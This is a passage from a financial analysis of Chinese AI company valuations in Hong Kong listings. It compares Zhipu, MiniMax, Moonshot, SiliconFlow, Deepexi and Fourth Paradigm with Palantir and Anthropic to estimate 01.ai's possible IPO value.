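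Those bonds make the fall in the share price a practical problem. According to the November filing, they convert at HK$892.50 a share and fall due in 2027. November's share price is below the conversion price, so at that level Zhipu, like MiniMax, would have to repay its bondholders in cash. Raising the money by selling new shares would mean issuing about 71 million, or 15 per cent of its present total, compared with 26 million if the bonds were converted.

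财新网 asked in June whether Zhipu's valuation as a "Chinese Anthropic" could hold up. Anthropic's listing in November allows a rough comparison. After its first day of trading, Anthropic was worth about 54 times its annualized first-half revenue. Zhipu had been worth almost 600 times at its June peak, so its buyers paid about eleven times as much for each dollar of sales as Anthropic's buyers did five months later. Investors do pay more for small companies with room to grow, and Anthropic's sales were more than a hundred times Zhipu's. But Anthropic also had the stronger models, and Zhipu's June price left almost no room for it to fall short. By late November, Zhipu's multiple had fallen to 72, still about a third higher than Anthropic's.

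Some professional investors were more hopeful about the market as a whole. The brokerage Guotai Junan International, which 曾 cites, considered Hong Kong shares cheap compared with those in other large markets. That view covered the whole exchange, including banks and property companies, so it gives little support to any particular price for an AI lab.

Private investors haven't marked down their prices in the same way. Moonshot's last round in October valued it at about 50 times its August ARR. Zhipu reported higher ARR than Moonshot but was worth less than half as much by late November. Moonshot may struggle to list above the price its newest shareholders paid unless its sales have grown very quickly since August.

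### Palantir and the enterprise AI companies

Few listed companies do what 01.ai does. The best known is Palantir, which Lee has taken as his model for the company. Fourth Paradigm (第四范式), from Beijing, sells software that large companies use to build AI for predictions and decisions. It listed in Hong Kong in September 2023. Deepexi (滴普科技), which listed there in October 2025, is the closest match because it organises clients' data and installs AI on top of it.

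The table uses the two Chinese companies' offer prices, because 01.ai will also sell shares to the public for the first time. Palantir's price is from the end of 2025, and the labs' figures are the latest given above. Revenue is for the last full year before the date of each price, except for the labs, where it is twice the revenue from the first half of 2026. The amounts are rounded.

| Company | Date of price | Value | Yearly revenue | Revenue growth | Gross margin | Price-to-sales ratio |
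|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth Paradigm | September 2023 | $3.3 billion | $420 million | 53% | 48% | 8 |
| Deepexi | October 2025 | $1.1 billion | $34 million | 88% | 52% | 33 |
| Palantir | 31 December 2025 | $424 billion | $4.5 billion | 56% | 82% | 95 |
| Zhipu | 24 November 2026 | $20.5 billion | $284 million | 400% | 26% | 72 |
| MiniMax | 7 December 2026 | $7.9 billion | $234 million | 283% | 18% | 34 |

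Growth doesn't explain these ratios very well. Fourth Paradigm and Palantir were growing at almost the same speed, but investors paid twelve times as much for a dollar of Palantir's sales. Part of the difference comes from profit, since Palantir keeps 82 cents of each dollar of sales after direct costs and made a net profit of about $1.6 billion in 2025, whereas Fourth Paradigm was losing money when it listed. Much of the rest comes from timing, since Fourth Paradigm listed in a weak market, before most investors had begun to pay extra for companies connected with AI.

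Palantir's history shows how much timing can matter. At the end of 2022 the company was worth about $13.5 billion, or 7 times that year's revenue. Three years later it was worth $424 billion, or 95 times revenue. Revenue had more than doubled and Palantir had become solidly profitable, but at 7 times revenue it would have been worth about $31 billion.

Deepexi's price, like the labs' prices, calls for caution. The company sold only about 8 per cent of its shares in the offering, and the price more than doubled on the first day. The ratio of 33 therefore understates what investors were willing to pay that week, but very few shares were available to trade at the first-day price.

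SiliconFlow (硅基流动), another Beijing company, is an infrastructure company in the more usual sense. It rents computing power, runs more than 170 models on it, mostly from other developers, and charges customers by the token or for reserved capacity. It also installs its software in clients' own data centres. Like 01.ai, it has no frontier model to pay for, so its accounts give some idea of the costs that remain when a company leaves model training to others.

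SiliconFlow had revenue of 55.3 million yuan in 2025, more than seven times the 2024 figure, and a net loss of 345.5 million yuan, according to its listing application. Its gross margin fell from 39.4 per cent to minus 24 per cent, meaning it spent 124 yuan to deliver every 100 yuan of sales. It also spent 209 million yuan on research, nearly four times its revenue. SiliconFlow says it had to invest heavily in computing power and research to expand. Its customers' token use more than tripled between December 2025 and April 2026.

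About half of SiliconFlow's revenue came from installations on clients' own machines, the part of its business most like 01.ai's. The number of those clients fell from 28 to 20 in 2025, but average revenue per client rose from 224,000 yuan to 1.3 million. 01.ai is also trying to win fewer, larger contracts. Across SiliconFlow's whole business, the five largest customers provided 45 per cent of revenue, down from 85 per cent a year earlier.

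The application gives no valuation, but SiliconFlow is applying as a pre-commercial company, so it must be worth at least HK$8 billion. That is more than 120 times its 2025 revenue, and it was losing money on each sale. A successful listing would show that Hong Kong investors will pay a very high multiple of revenue for a company without a frontier model if its usage is growing fast enough. It would help 01.ai less, since 01.ai sells contracts and has closed its public API.

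### What the ratios would mean for 01.ai

01.ai's 2025 revenue of 250 million yuan is about $36 million. Multiplying it by each ratio gives these values, which are illustrations and not forecasts:

| Ratio taken from | Ratio | 01.ai's value |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth Paradigm at its listing | 8 | $0.3 billion |
| Deepexi at its listing | 33 | $1.2 billion |
| MiniMax, 7 December 2026 | 34 | $1.2 billion |
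| Zhipu, 24 November 2026 | 72 | $2.6 billion |
| Palantir, end of 2025 | 95 | $3.4 billion |
| Zhipu, 31 August 2026 | 250 | $8.9 billion |

At the lowest value, 01.ai could not list, at least on its 2025 revenue, because it would be well below the minimum of HK$4 billion (about $510 million). The two highest values are hard to defend. Zhipu's August ratio was so high because its sales had multiplied since June, and 01.ai has reported no similar growth.

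Palantir's ratio of value to revenue may not apply to 01.ai either, even though 01.ai has borrowed much of Palantir's method. Investors ultimately pay for profit, and 01.ai probably makes less of it than Palantir on each dollar of revenue. If 01.ai's gross margin is about 38 per cent, like that of Zhipu's on-premises business, and investors pay as much for each dollar of its gross profit as they do for Palantir's, the ratio falls from 95 to 44 and 01.ai's value from $3.4 billion to about $1.6 billion.

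Even that assumes 01.ai's gross profit is as dependable as Palantir's. Palantir has sold to the American government for two decades and can show investors how much its existing customers spend each year. 01.ai has published no such record and doesn't sell in the United States, where Palantir earns most of its money. Palantir's shares are also easy to sell in large amounts. 01.ai may offer only a small part of the company to the public, which could push its share price up at first and make it fall further when lock-ups end.

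Deepexi is the most useful comparison because it sells a similar service, is listed on the same exchange, and had almost the same revenue in the year before its listing as 01.ai had in 2025. Deepexi's ratio would put 01.ai slightly above 01.ai's 2023 valuation. Investors would want to know whether 01.ai's gross margin is near Deepexi's 52 per cent. They might pay more for Lee's reputation and foreign business, or less because sales depend so heavily on him.

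The result also depends on 01.ai's 2026 revenue, which it has yet to report. If revenue reaches 750 million yuan, Deepexi's ratio gives a value of about $3.5 billion. Fourth Paradigm's gives about $860 million, enough to meet the listing requirement. If revenue stays at 250 million yuan, investors will probably also apply a lower ratio because the company has stopped growing, which would put its value at less than a third of these figures.

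Buyers in the pre-IPO round will probably ask for a lower price than the one they expect at the listing, because they may have to hold their shares for months after it. They will also have more companies to choose from. Lee expects to close the round early in 2027, when Zhipu's early shareholders may begin to sell and Moonshot and DeepSeek hope to list. An investor who wants a Chinese AI company will then have less need to settle for one that has stopped making models.
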